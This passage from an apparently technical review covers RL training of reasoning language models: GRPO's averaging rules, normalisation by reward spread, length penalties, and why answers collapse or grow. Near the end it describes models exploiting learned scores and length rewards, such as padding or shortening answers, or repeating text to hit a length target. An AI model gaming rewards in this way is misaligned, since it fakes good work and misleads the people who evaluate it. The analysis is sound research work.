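Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more terms in its sum, so the numerator grows with the denominator. This is true of the loss. Before the first update, the 1,000-token wrong answer contributes 1,000 terms of size 1, divided by 1,000, so its loss is 1, the same as for a 100-token wrong answer.

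They attribute longer answers to the sign of the advantage alone. Their theorem takes one sampled answer and considers a new policy that differs from the old one only in the probability of the final end token. Let $\rho$ be the new probability divided by the old. For a wrong answer of $T$ tokens with advantage −1, the loss is

$$\frac{(T-1)+\rho}{T}$$

so making the end token less likely lowers the loss, until $\rho$ reaches the clipping limit of 0.8. For a right answer the signs are reversed, and making the end token more likely lowers the loss until $\rho$ reaches 1.2. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer answers.

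The theorem is correct for the answer it considers, but the policy also samples answers that pass the same point without stopping. Suppose the model has made a fatal mistake by token 100. Half the time it stops there, and otherwise it writes on to 1,000 tokens, and it is wrong either way. With an advantage of −1 and no division by length, the rule for logits gives these changes at token 100:

- When the model stops, the end token's logit falls by 0.5.
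- When the model continues, the end token's logit rises by 0.5.

Without the division by length, the average change is zero. With it, the fall is 0.005 and the rise only 0.0005, for an average change of −0.00225. So in this case the division lengthens wrong answers, not the negative advantage alone. If the model is instead sure to be right from token 100 onward, the signs are reversed and the division favours stopping.

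Liu, Chen and colleagues are therefore right about the gradient, and Fatemi and colleagues are right that the loss itself doesn't fall with length. Another theorem by Fatemi and colleagues relies on dividing each answer's loss by its length. It shows that when two correct answers have the same advantage, the first token of the shorter one usually gets the stronger push. The condition for this result contains the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from the division. Without the division, the ratio disappears and so does the general preference for the shorter answer.

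They also warn that removing the length from the denominator makes the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Replacing the length with a constant of similar size, as Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend, avoids this increase.

Dividing by length has no net effect on length if short and long answers to a question are right equally often. The pushes of +0.01 and −0.01 on the short answers cancel, as do the smaller pushes on the long ones. Once the text so far makes success more or less likely, right answers get shorter and wrong ones longer, so the overall average can move either way. The average rose in the GRPO runs, possibly because wrong answers have more room to grow than right answers have to shrink.

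### Other ways to average

DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, adds up the loss over all the tokens in the group and divides by their total number. For the group of eight, the weights are as follows, with a constant of 3,000 for Dr. GRPO:

| Rule | Each token, right answer | Each token, wrong answer | Whole right answer | Whole wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | 0.00125 | 0.000125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
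| Per token (DAPO) | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 0.023 | 0.227 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 0.042 |

When answers differ in length, no rule can weight every token equally and also weight every answer equally. Token-level averaging removes most of the length effect, but a little remains because one long answer increases the divisor for the whole group.

In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object that token-level averaging lets either the right or the wrong answers dominate if they are longer. In the example, wrong answers have ten times the total weight of right ones. Their alternative takes one average over the tokens of all right answers and another over the tokens of all wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers in it. In the example this gives the same weights as GRPO, so a token in a wrong answer again counts a tenth as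 much as one in a right answer.

They tested the three rules with everything else in DAPO unchanged, on groups of 16 answers and for 500 training steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the end of training:

| Model and training set | Per answer | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
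| Qwen3 1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

The peak accuracies differ by at most 1.3 points. The differences are larger at the end of training, when token-level averaging had the lowest accuracy in three of the four cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that token-level averaging suits models whose answers vary a lot in length, and that averaging per answer suits models whose wrong answers are much longer than their right ones. The answer lengths measured for the two models fit this explanation, but two models are a small sample.

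They show that the loss under token-level averaging stays far above zero, but this is weaker evidence of bias than they suggest. In the example group, the loss is 0.82 before the first update only because the wrong answers are longer. The standard policy gradient has the same imbalance, since a long answer contains more tokens and each gets the full advantage. Token-level averaging may well make training less stable, but its weighting is closer to the gradient of expected reward than GRPO's is.

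### Evidence from larger models

The clearest test on a larger model concerns GSPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio for each whole answer and clips whole answers instead of tokens. It also divides by length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, multiplied each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. They trained two Qwen models, with a maximum answer length of 32,768 tokens:

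| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, division cancelled | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, division cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the division by length made answers longer here, whereas in the Dr. GRPO experiments it kept them from growing. Liu, Yin and colleagues explain that GSPO's clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the right answers dominate the update, and the division favours the short ones among them. They also compared the two methods on a Qwen vision-language model, changing only the loss function. GRPO lengthened the answers and GSPO shortened them, although both divide by length.

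The training data also affected whether answers grew or shrank. With GSPO, the image model's answers collapsed in length when it trained on a set of questions about images, but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. Dividing by length can therefore contribute to growth or collapse, depending on which answers succeed and which ones clipping discards.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to find many objects in an image, adopts Dr. GRPO's constant for a similar reason. Early in training, short outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, and dividing by length strengthened the push towards listing fewer objects. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning. It uses token-level averaging because averaging per answer would weaken learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

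Other tests found little effect on accuracy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on GSM8K scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO, and 52.6% with standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about 1.1 points is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, concludes that the averaging rule and the normalisation mainly affect how quickly a model improves rather than its final performance.

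An unbiased rule doesn't guarantee a good length either. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, a Qwen3 4B base model trained with token-level averaging and no length penalty wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and scored 19.5%. The best run with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens.

### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

GRPO's other division, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, magnifies small rewards for brevity, as it did with the discount used by Ayoub and colleagues. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two right answers of 200 and 210 tokens differ in reward by only about 0.001, but they get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if one were right and the other wrong. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the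 difference.

Larger groups behave in much the same way. Suppose seven right answers have 200 tokens and an eighth has 210. The longer one gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. A wrong answer grouped with seven right ones would also get −2.65, and the right ones +0.38.

Advantages can't grow without limit. In a group of $G$ answers they add up to 0 and their squares add up to $G$. If one advantage is $a$, the other $G-1$ must add up to $-a$, and their squares then add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. It follows that

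$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |a|\le\sqrt{G-1}$$

which is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.94 for a group of 64. An answer reaches this limit when all the others earn the same reward as each other.

But the bound does not limit how small a difference in length can produce such an advantage. A change in one reward alters the advantages roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the eighth answer were only one token longer than the others, its advantage would still be −2.65 without the small constant in the denominator, and about −0.65 with a constant of 0.0001.

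In a group with four right and four wrong answers, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, and the same ten extra tokens change a right answer's advantage by 0.002. In the all-right group, the gap between the longer answer and the others was about 3, or 1,500 times as much. The pressure on length is therefore weak while the model still gets some answers in a group wrong, and jumps once it gets them all right. Making the length term tiny so that accuracy comes first works within mixed groups, but not across the whole training set.

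Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the general formula. If $R$ is the reward for the task, $S$ a score that is higher for shorter answers and $\lambda_S$ its weight, the advantage is

$$A=\frac{(R-\mu_R)+\lambda_S(S-\mu_S)}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\lambda_S^2\sigma_S^2+2\lambda_S\sigma_{RS}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations within the group and $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance. When every answer earns the same $R$, this reduces to $(S-\mu_S)/\sigma_S$. The weight $\lambda_S$ has cancelled out, which is why a mild discount pushes towards shortness about as hard as a strong one.

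When every answer in a group is wrong, the same formula rewards the shortest one, a problem that *EFRame* (2025) also describes. This is one way runs with length penalties collapse. Li and colleagues avoid it by multiplying the two rewards rather than adding them, so wrong answers earn 0 at any length. But when every answer in a group is right, the product is just $S$, and the weight of the length term still largely cancels. *APR* (2026) instead follows DAPO in dropping groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

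Removing the division by the standard deviation would make small differences count as small again, and it would also change how much each question counts. When the model answers each question eight times, the division gives a question it gets right once 66% of the total weight of one it gets right four times. Without the division, that falls to 44%. Liu, Chen and colleagues regard the extra weight that the division gives to very easy and very hard questions as a bias. *DisCO* (2025) points out that Dr. GRPO still weights questions unequally, in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer.

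In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and Yin (2026) argue for keeping the division. They show that it adapts the size of the update to each question, and prove that under certain conditions this speeds up learning. In their experiments at 7 billion parameters, however, the results with and without it were statistically indistinguishable.

Removing the division can do harm when the reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, the model produced the right format 76% of the time with standard GRPO and never without the division. Accuracy was about the same, at 30% and 29%.

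*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* isolates the effect on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, using a reward for diverse answers instead of short ones. According to its calculations, the division changes the probability at which training settles by up to 0.19. The trained models came within 0.01 of the predicted values for groups of four and eight. The experiment confirms that the division can change what a model of this size learns, but it doesn't measure length. Some recent systems omit the division, including the length-control system in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026).

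### When every answer earns the same reward

Fatemi and colleagues observed the collapse to fewer than 80 tokens in groups of this kind, where every answer was wrong and only the KL penalty remained. Their model, R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. They plot the minimum length, so the evidence is strongest for the shortest answers and doesn't show how much a typical answer shrank.

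GRPO's usual formula gives another reason to doubt their explanation that short answers incur a smaller KL penalty. The formula averages the penalty over each answer's tokens, so an answer doesn't get a lower penalty just for having fewer tokens. The penalty is also part of the loss, not the reward, so it doesn't affect the advantage, and a short answer gets no credit for avoiding it. The penalty's gradient only pulls token probabilities back towards the reference model.

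If training starts from the reference model, the gradient of the KL penalty is zero too, and the policy shouldn't move. The reward stayed at zero throughout, so a lucky right answer can't have started the collapse either. A detail of the program or accumulated numerical errors are more likely causes. Repeating the run without the KL penalty would show whether the penalty contributed.

Problems that the model always solves have the same effect on the advantages. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the model on eight MATH problems, progress stalled once it consistently solved all of them. They wanted shorter answers, and they recommend PPO for this because length still affects PPO's advantages. In a large training set, the effect is harder to see because other groups still contain both right and wrong answers.

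## Why do length penalties cause collapse, and which ones hold?

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which can turn a tiny reward for brevity into a strong push toward short answers. This matters most when designers add such a reward on purpose, usually because a model keeps writing long after it has found the answer. Many length penalties work for a while, but then answers shrink further and accuracy falls. One possible cause is that any penalty per token makes giving up immediately the best choice on a question the model can't solve. A useful first check of any design is therefore how it rewards a short wrong answer.

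### What a short wrong answer earns

Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ the answer's length, $L$ the length limit and $\alpha$ the weight of the length term. The simplest design charges every answer for every token:

$$r=c-\alpha\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

A wrong answer of a few tokens earns almost 0, and one that runs to the limit earns $-\alpha$. A second design pays a bonus for brevity to right answers only, so a wrong answer earns 0 at any length:

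$$r=c+\alpha\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

Both measure length against a limit that is the same for every question. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each right answer with the other right answers to the same question:

$$r=c\left[1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\bar\ell_c}{s_c}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar\ell_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' lengths, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, and one that is one standard deviation longer gets 0.85. Every right answer still gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

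The penalty in Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, is also relative to the group but doesn't spare wrong answers. As Li and colleagues set it out, the length term runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest, except that a wrong answer can't earn more than 0. Their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, divides the reward by a factor that grows with length relative to the group's average $\bar\ell$:

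$$r=\frac{c}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Other designs weaken the penalty on hard questions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one, the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates difficulty from the share of sampled answers that are right. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, use the number of right answers in the group, $n$:

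$$r=1-\alpha\,(1-e^{-\alpha n})\,\frac{\ell-\bar\ell_c}{s_c}\quad\text{for a right answer}$$

With the paper's $\alpha$ of 0.2 and groups of eight answers, one standard deviation of extra length lowers a correct answer's reward by 0.16 when all eight answers are right and by 0.07 when two are. A wrong answer earns 0, or −1 if it exceeds the length limit.

L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trains a model to follow a token count that the user writes in the prompt. In its exact version, the reward is $c-\alpha|\ell-\ell_T|$, where $\ell_T$ is the target. This is the only one of these designs that penalizes a wrong answer for being too short. But the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model can reach an exact target by repeating itself.

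| Design | Wrong answer, almost no tokens | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per token | 0 | $-\alpha$ at the limit |
| Bonus for short right answers | 0 | 0 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 0 | $-0.5\alpha$ if longest in the group |
| GR3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tan and colleagues | 0 | 0, or −1 past the limit |
| L1 | $-\alpha\,\ell_T$ | $-\alpha\,(\ell-\ell_T)$ |

### Eleven rewards on one model

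In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of a length penalty causes the collapse. They trained Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO under 11 different rewards, keeping everything else the same. Each run lasted 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per problem. They call a run collapsed when its average reasoning on MATH-500 drops below about 500 tokens and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps.

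Their cleanest comparison gives right answers the same bonus throughout and varies only the weight $\beta$ of a length term for wrong answers:

$$r=c+0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)-\beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy and average tokens during training:

| Step | $\beta=0$, first run | $\beta=0$, second run | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.10$ |
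|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

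All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Of the two runs without that term, the first remained stable and the second collapsed.

Even the first run kept its accuracy only on the easier tests. By step 1,200, its accuracy on OlympiadBench had fallen from 55.3% to 33.2%, about the same as the 32.5% of a collapsed run with a fixed penalty per token. On AIME 2025, it solved 3 of the 30 problems, down from 9 before training.

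Lee and colleagues propose two pathways to collapse. The first starts from wrong answers. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the length term makes long wrong answers slightly worse than short ones, and this effect adds up over thousands of updates. In a group with only wrong answers, the answers differ only in length, and they argue that the advantages then grow without limit as the lengths converge. The second pathway is the same process among right answers, which explains why a bonus given only to right answers can also fail. They describe this second pathway as a matter of chance that depends on how training begins.

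### Does the explanation fit the experiment?

However, the paper's printed formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward. Its term for wrong answers rises from $-\beta$ for an empty answer to 0 at the length limit. The appendix repeats this formula for all three runs, but the proof in the same appendix assumes that the reward for wrong answers falls with length. Either the code used a different formula from the printed one, or the first pathway can't have caused these collapses.

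If the experiments used the formula as printed, the term for wrong answers should have slowed the shortening. The results fit this reading. Among the four collapsed runs, those with a larger $\beta$ had longer answers at steps 400 and 1,200, and accuracy fell later in the two runs with the larger weights. But each of these settings was run only once, so the pattern could be chance.

The other collapsed runs don't show that penalizing long wrong answers causes collapse either. Lee and colleagues adapted GRPO-LEAD and ReCut from earlier work. Their printed GRPO-LEAD formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and their ReCut formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. Both runs still collapsed, to 55.8% and 65.6% on MATH-500. Only the fixed penalty per token, which ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens, penalizes wrong answers more for being longer. All the collapsed runs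 with printed formulas give shorter right answers a higher reward.

Advantages in a group of $G$ answers can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in magnitude, or about 3.9 in groups of 16, so the claim that they are unlimited is also wrong. In the paper's example of two wrong answers, the advantages stay at +1 and −1 however close the lengths become.

Lee and colleagues report that in collapsing runs, the share of groups with identical rewards rose above 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 0.35. A rising share may be a useful warning sign, but it isn't evidence of explosive updates, because groups with identical rewards have advantages of zero.

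A penalty with a threshold stops pushing answers to be shorter once all of them are below the threshold. This explains its stability better than their other argument, that it is safe because the reward has no slope on either side. GRPO uses only the differences in reward between sampled answers, not the slope, and a threshold creates a difference whenever answers fall on both sides of it.

Five runs are also too few to settle whether $\beta$ affects collapse. If it had no effect and four of the five runs would have collapsed anyway, the survivor would be one of the two runs with $\beta=0$ 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report collapse in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in one of the six others. That makes 14 cases, but they describe only 11 configurations and a repeat of one of them.

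Their second pathway, which doesn't involve infinite advantages, is the more plausible cause. When the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a group are right 44% of the time, and in those groups the weight of 0.3 cancels out. Groups with only wrong answers are rarer, at 2.8% for a problem that the model solves 20% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed bonus for short right answers is unstable under GRPO in this set-up, but not that a length term on wrong answers makes the difference.

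### ACOER

Lee and colleagues designed a reward called ACOER, for "Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward", to block both pathways. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. A right answer earns

$$r=1+\alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-\ell/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of the running average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The budget shrinks as those answers get shorter, so the bonus doesn't keep rising just because the model has become more concise. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at each update while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than 2 points over the last 100 steps.

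| Test | Before training | GRPO, accuracy reward only | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 4,091 | 88.4%, 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 78.1%, 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 36.7%, 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 | 56.2%, 7,982 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

These are large savings at about the same accuracy, and the paper reports that the gains in accuracy are too small to be significant. But the savings lowered accuracy on level 5, the hardest level of MATH-500, from 78.4% to 74.6%.

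ACOER's stability has been shown in only one run. One of the two runs with a fixed bonus also finished without collapsing, so this result is little evidence that the adaptive parts help. There is also reason to doubt the adaptive weight $\alpha_t$ because, like a fixed weight, it cancels out when every answer in a group is right. Lowering it after accuracy drops therefore reduces the pressure to shorten answers mainly in groups with both right and wrong answers. The printed formula is also incomplete. While the budget is above its minimum, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number for any right answer more than 2% longer than the running average, so the code must cap the penalty somehow.

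### When the weight stops mattering

Arora and Zanette had tested the effect of the division directly a year earlier. They trained 1.5B and 7B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen for only 100 steps, and subtracted the average reward of the other answers without dividing by the standard deviation. With $\alpha=0.1$, the 7B model used 36% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost 2.2 points of accuracy. With $\alpha=0.2$, it used 83% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 27% fewer on AIME 2024, where it lost about 4 points. Raising the weight $\alpha$ shortened answers and somewhat lowered accuracy.

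Then they added the division, so that $\alpha$ no longer mattered in groups with only right answers. Length and accuracy both dropped sharply. Wrong answers received a reward of 0 in this experiment, so collapse can happen without a length term on wrong answers.

Li and colleagues later ran the same reward for 800 steps on a 1.5B model, but with GRPO's usual advantages:

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
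|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

The damage occurred only on the easier test. When asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one of these models wrote a single faulty line of working and then answered "-2i" instead of −2 + 7i.

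Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the $s_c$ in the reward. On easy questions the right answers have similar lengths, so $s_c$ is small and a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. That is true, but the sigmoid limits how much reward a long answer can lose. At a weight of 0.01, the longest right answer earns at most 0.01 less than the shortest, which could hardly lower accuracy by 11 points by itself. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards must have magnified the difference, as Arora and Zanette had warned. The comparison therefore shows that Arora and Zanette's reward fails with GRPO's advantages, but it doesn't show whether the reward would last 800 steps with their own.

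GR3 measures length relative to the group's average instead of its spread, so small deviations stay small in the reward. It also removes groups in which every answer earns the top reward, where the division does the most harm. Li and colleagues use a short trial to find the largest $\alpha$ at which a correct answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. For mathematics, this was 0.33.

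A 7B model trained with GR3 scored 46.9% on AIME 2025 using 8,582 tokens, while the same model trained with GRPO scored 44.7% using 12,540. On a programming test, the GR3 model scored 41.6% and the GRPO model 42.4%, but the GR3 model used about a third fewer tokens.

They credit multiplying the reward by a length term with preventing collapse, because adding a length term reduced accuracy at every weight they tried, and training with the Kimi k1.5 penalty collapsed. But their appendix shows that when rewards are only 0 or 1, multiplying is the same as adding a length term for right answers alone. The protection comes from not rewarding wrong answers for being short, so any reward with that property offers the same protection.

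### Easing the pressure on hard questions

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, offer a different reason why a bonus for right answers can fail. They argue that wrong answers, which earn 0, lower the group's average and so make right answers look too long. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the penalty is $\alpha$ per token and GRPO's division is left out, the advantage of a right answer is

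$$A=(1-p)(1-\alpha\bar\ell_c)-\alpha(\ell-\bar\ell_c)$$

after a rearrangement of their formula. The second part, which ranks right answers by length, doesn't depend on $p$. Wrong answers in the group therefore don't make the length penalty any stronger. The length term only weakens the credit for being right, by 20% if the average right answer loses 0.2.

The results also only partly support their second point, that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard questions and too mild on easy ones. They trained DeepScaleR 1.5B with GRPO and a linear length penalty on correct answers. Accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5% on AIME 2025, but here too it fell further on the easier questions, dropping from 86.9% to 77.2% on GSM8K as answers there shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224.

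The paper's own method computes separate advantages for accuracy and length. It compares lengths only among correct answers and scales the length advantage by difficulty, multiplying it by $p$. Accuracy stayed at 86.9% on GSM8K with 672 tokens and was 29.8% on AIME 2025 with 6,109 tokens. But the method also omits GRPO's division, so the difficulty scaling may not fully explain these results.

Tan and colleagues keep the division but correct its results. They noticed that a long right answer can get a negative advantage, and that a wrong answer can get a positive one if others in its group exceed the length limit. So they raise the advantage of every right answer to at least the smallest positive advantage in the group, and cap the advantage of wrong answers at 0. Training accuracy was lower without this step. A 7B model trained with it averaged 71.1% and 4,656 tokens on four mathematics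 tests, compared with 71.3% and 7,263 tokens for GRPO.

### Counting steps instead of tokens

A per-token penalty penalizes a necessary check as much as a pointless repetition. *Step-GRPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts reasoning steps, which it separates at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A right answer earns a bonus if it has fewer steps than the average right answer in its group, and loses some reward if it has more. During training, *Step-GRPO* also stops an answer at one of these words if the model is already confident of its result, so that the model trains on examples of right answers that stop early.

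In a run with the Kimi k1.5 penalty, validation accuracy fell from about 0.82 to 0.74 as the answers shortened. With Step-GRPO, accuracy stayed near 0.82 while the answers shortened from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000. Across six tests, Qwen3 8B scored 82.1% with Step-GRPO, 80.9% with plain GRPO and 78.4% with the Kimi penalty. The model trained with the Kimi penalty gave the shortest answers of the three, so part of its lower score may be due to stronger compression.

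When Chen and colleagues averaged the number of steps over all answers instead of only the right ones, average accuracy on three tests fell from 76.5% to 72.6%. They explain that wrong answers which give up early lower the average step count, so the reward treats a normal solution as too long. This argument works better here than it does for Peng and colleagues' group baseline, because here the average step count is part of the reward.

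Penalizing the number of steps doesn't by itself protect accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that penalizing every step by the same fixed amount severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps preserved average accuracy at 53.4% with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which distributes the penalty unevenly, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

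### Charging wrong answers without a collapse

Some designs penalize wrong answers for length and still avoid collapse, at least for a time. DAPO's penalty is zero until an answer comes near the length limit, then falls steadily to −1, whether the answer is right or wrong. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3 8B trained this way scored 80.4%, almost the same as with plain GRPO, and used about a third fewer tokens than the original model. The 1.7B model scored 61.5%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a similar penalty and reduces it for right answers to hard questions, but always applies it in full to wrong answers. With either penalty, shortening a wrong answer that is already well below the limit doesn't increase its reward.

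In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a 7B model to answer questions about sound recordings. They give every answer, right or wrong, a length reward of $1-\ell/L$ times a weight, so a short wrong answer earns nearly the full length reward. But another model also scores the reasoning against a list of criteria, such as whether it refers to what is audible in the recording, and longer reasoning tends to meet more of them. They report that the reasoning settled at a stable length, neither collapsing nor growing without limit.

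They explain the stable length as a balance between the criteria reward, which alone would favour ever longer reasoning, and the length reward, which alone would favour none. A model that immediately gives a wrong answer collects the length reward but loses most of the reward for reasoning, so giving up does not necessarily increase its total reward.

### What the stable designs share

Most of the designs that held either give wrong answers no reward for being short or reward them only for staying under the length limit. This removes the reason to give up on hard questions, but it doesn't rule out collapse. A fixed bonus for right answers failed in one of Lee and colleagues' two runs, and models trained with rewards of this kind also lost much accuracy on easy tests in Li's and Peng's experiments.

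A second feature is a way to stop GRPO's division from magnifying length differences when every answer in a group is right. Arora and Zanette and Peng and colleagues leave out the division. GR3 removes these all-correct groups, and Tan and colleagues correct the advantages afterwards. ACOER and Step-GRPO have no such protection, although counting steps produces more ties than counting tokens, and tied answers get no push to be shorter.

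Many of the designs also measure an answer's length against that of recent or current correct answers, and some ease the pressure to be brief when the model is struggling. No experiment covered here varies these features one at a time over long runs with several repeats. Run length matters because Lee and colleagues' models still scored above 86% at step 400, and most of them collapsed later. Arora and Zanette trained for 100 steps, as did Chen and colleagues, while GR3's mathematics runs lasted 1,000 steps and ACOER's lasted 1,200.

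## How do models exploit learned scores by writing too little or too much?

Even without a length penalty, a reward can depend on length by accident. When designers can't check an answer directly, or want feedback on unfinished work, they use a stand-in for correctness, such as a model's rating of each step, the policy's own confidence or the layout of the answer. These stand-ins depend on features of the text, many of which change with length. For example, a short answer gives a grader fewer places to find a mistake, while a long one can collect more points. As a result, the score is often easiest to earn at a particular length, whether or not the answer is right.

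Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO using a reward formula that favoured a set length and didn't check whether answers were right. A correctly formatted answer earned 1 point, plus up to 1 more for its length, with the length bonus peaking at a chosen percentage of the 3,072-token limit. When the peak was between 40% and 80% of the limit, the model averaged 55.4% to 57.4% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% for a model trained on correctness. When the peak was at the limit itself, answers quickly grew until they were cut off. When it was at 10%, or about 307 tokens, answers shrank throughout training. Designers don't choose the length that a learned score favours, so they may discover it only when answers start moving towards it.

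### Adding up the scores of steps

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. Researchers have mostly used such models to pick the best of several finished answers, typically judging each answer by its worst step. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the step scores instead, so any extra step that scores above zero raises the total reward. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a 5-step answer can receive at most 5, while a 20-step answer can receive up to 20.

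Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, illustrate the effect with a nine-step answer from training. The first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out, with the first mistake in step 5. The table shows the credit each step receives from the sum and from their alternative, PURE, before any baseline or KL penalty:

| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
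| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
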